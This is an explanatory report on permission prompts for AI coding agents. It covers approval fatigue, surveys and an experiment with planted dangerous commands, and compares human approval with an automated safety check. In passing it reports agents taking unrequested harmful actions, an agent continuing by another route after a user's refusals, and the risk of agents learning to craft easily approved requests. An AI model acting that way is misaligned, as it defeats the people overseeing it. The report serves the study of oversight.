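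## Permission prompts and the people who answer them

In the AM-Bench tests, agents rarely asked about limits that a request had left out. With permission prompts, the software that runs the agent stops it before certain kinds of action and asks a person to approve them, so the agent doesn't have to notice that a limit is missing.

### How the prompts work

Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode, in which Claude Code can freely read files in the project folder but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In an example from Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command. The developer can approve the command once, approve it along with similar future commands, or refuse. Some prompts also offer to switch to a mode with fewer interruptions. If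 the developer refuses, the agent normally stops unless she adds a comment, in which case it continues with the comment as guidance.

If a person must approve any command that could delete a database, they can read the command itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. But the rule guarantees only that somebody answers the prompt, so it protects the database only if that person would refuse a dangerous command.

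### What the approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests for approval.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review commands, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The steps users take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks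 bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem, and in 80 of those the actions were approved automatically.

Independent surveys also suggest that many developers pay limited attention to permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

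Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. An action such as reading a secret file may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it.

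Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, so they can't measure how many dangerous commands people would let through.

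### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

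The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
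| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either one were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

Adding the check to human review would have raised the share from 13.6% to 89.6%. The check alone would have come within about half a percentage point of that, and keeping human review would still have required people to answer every prompt.

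People were also worse at catching the commands that the check missed. They refused 6 of those 116 commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked harmless to people. A person is therefore a weaker backup for the check than the overall rate suggests, just as several models are less useful together when they make the same mistakes.

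Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, although those who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

Fatigue within a session can explain only part of the failure, however, because people caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have formed a habit of approving in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. Regular breaks might keep the rate from falling to 5%, but there is no reason to expect them to raise it much above 17%.

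### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so the people who approve nearly all permission requests are clearly able to refuse.

A developer may see one plan at the start of a task, and then dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. If she has approved the last 60 commands without trouble, she has some reason to expect the next one to be safe.

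A plan also gives her more to judge than a command does, because she can compare what the agent intends to do with what she asked for. A command may show very little of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

The stakes also feel different to the person. A bad plan will almost certainly waste her time, while carelessly approving a command usually has no consequences. In rare cases that approval may do far more harm than a bad plan, but she has probably never experienced one.

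Finally, she may want something different. If a plan proposes rewriting the login page and she wanted only a new button, she can reject it without finding a mistake. She usually has no such preference about which command the agent uses to list some files. A plan therefore works like a clarifying question, which she can answer with authority. A permission prompt is also a question, but to answer it well she often has to work out what a command would do, which in practice tests her technical knowledge.

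The 39% figure is therefore less encouraging than it looks. Many of the rejections may have been about what people wanted, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

A smaller experiment suggests that people do better when unwanted actions are common and the prompts are easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain words. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones.

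That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Personal preference clearly played a part in Yan's results. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

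### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work longer without interruption. The company also designed the experiment and built the automated check. These are good reasons to want an independent replication, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that modest design flaws probably wouldn't reverse the result for commands of this kind.

It is harder to know how the result applies to people's own work, because the testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, and would recognise the names of files that matter to her.

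Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, and Claude Code's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so some of the difference may reflect riskier tasks in the manual sessions.

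The most important limitation is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, while real cases often depend on what the user meant. In March, Anthropic had tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the check here because they know what they meant and don't have to infer it. The testers couldn't show this advantage because they were not working on their own projects and the command was dangerous however the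 task was interpreted.

Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such cases in their own work, but nobody has measured how often. The March post says the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and can't simply replace such review on high-stakes systems. The August experiment compared the check with how people typically answer prompts, not with careful review.

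### The change of default

Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the automated check, was optional when Anthropic introduced it in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

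Anthropic later extended the change, and from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on all plans, unless a user or an organisation chooses otherwise. That version was out by September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Some actions still require a person's approval, including any the user has listed as needing it.

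Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, mildly objects that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it, though Vonk had chosen auto mode in June, knowing what it did. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

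Willison's suggestion doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising danger, but it is less practical when the task is to change something valuable, such as a live database.

### Whether fewer prompts would get more attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires, not tests with people, to argue that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. The automated check could select which actions to ask about. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If the check flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones (the rate Anthropic reported in March), it flags 89 dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones. A person who reviewed only these would see fewer than 500 prompts instead of 100,000, and nearly one in five would involve a dangerous action, instead of one in 1,000.

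This might restore some of the attention people give to plans, but Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt it. In one version, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who had to approve everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

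In a third version, people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, yet reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

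Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that careless approvals could also affect training. If developers treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well, they may train agents to produce requests that tired people find easy to approve. RLHF has the same problem with human ratings. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise against tools that treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired or in a hurry.

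Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting people review related actions together, planting known errors to test their attention, and, at important moments, asking reflective questions such as what assumption an approval rests on. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether an action can be undone and let people refuse a whole approach. One developer they interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. These proposals are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

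For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves. Ordinary permission prompts are unlikely to be enough, since even early in a session Anthropic's testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands. It may help to show people something concrete, such as an exact list of changes, so they can see what they are agreeing to. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and changes to live systems without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people.
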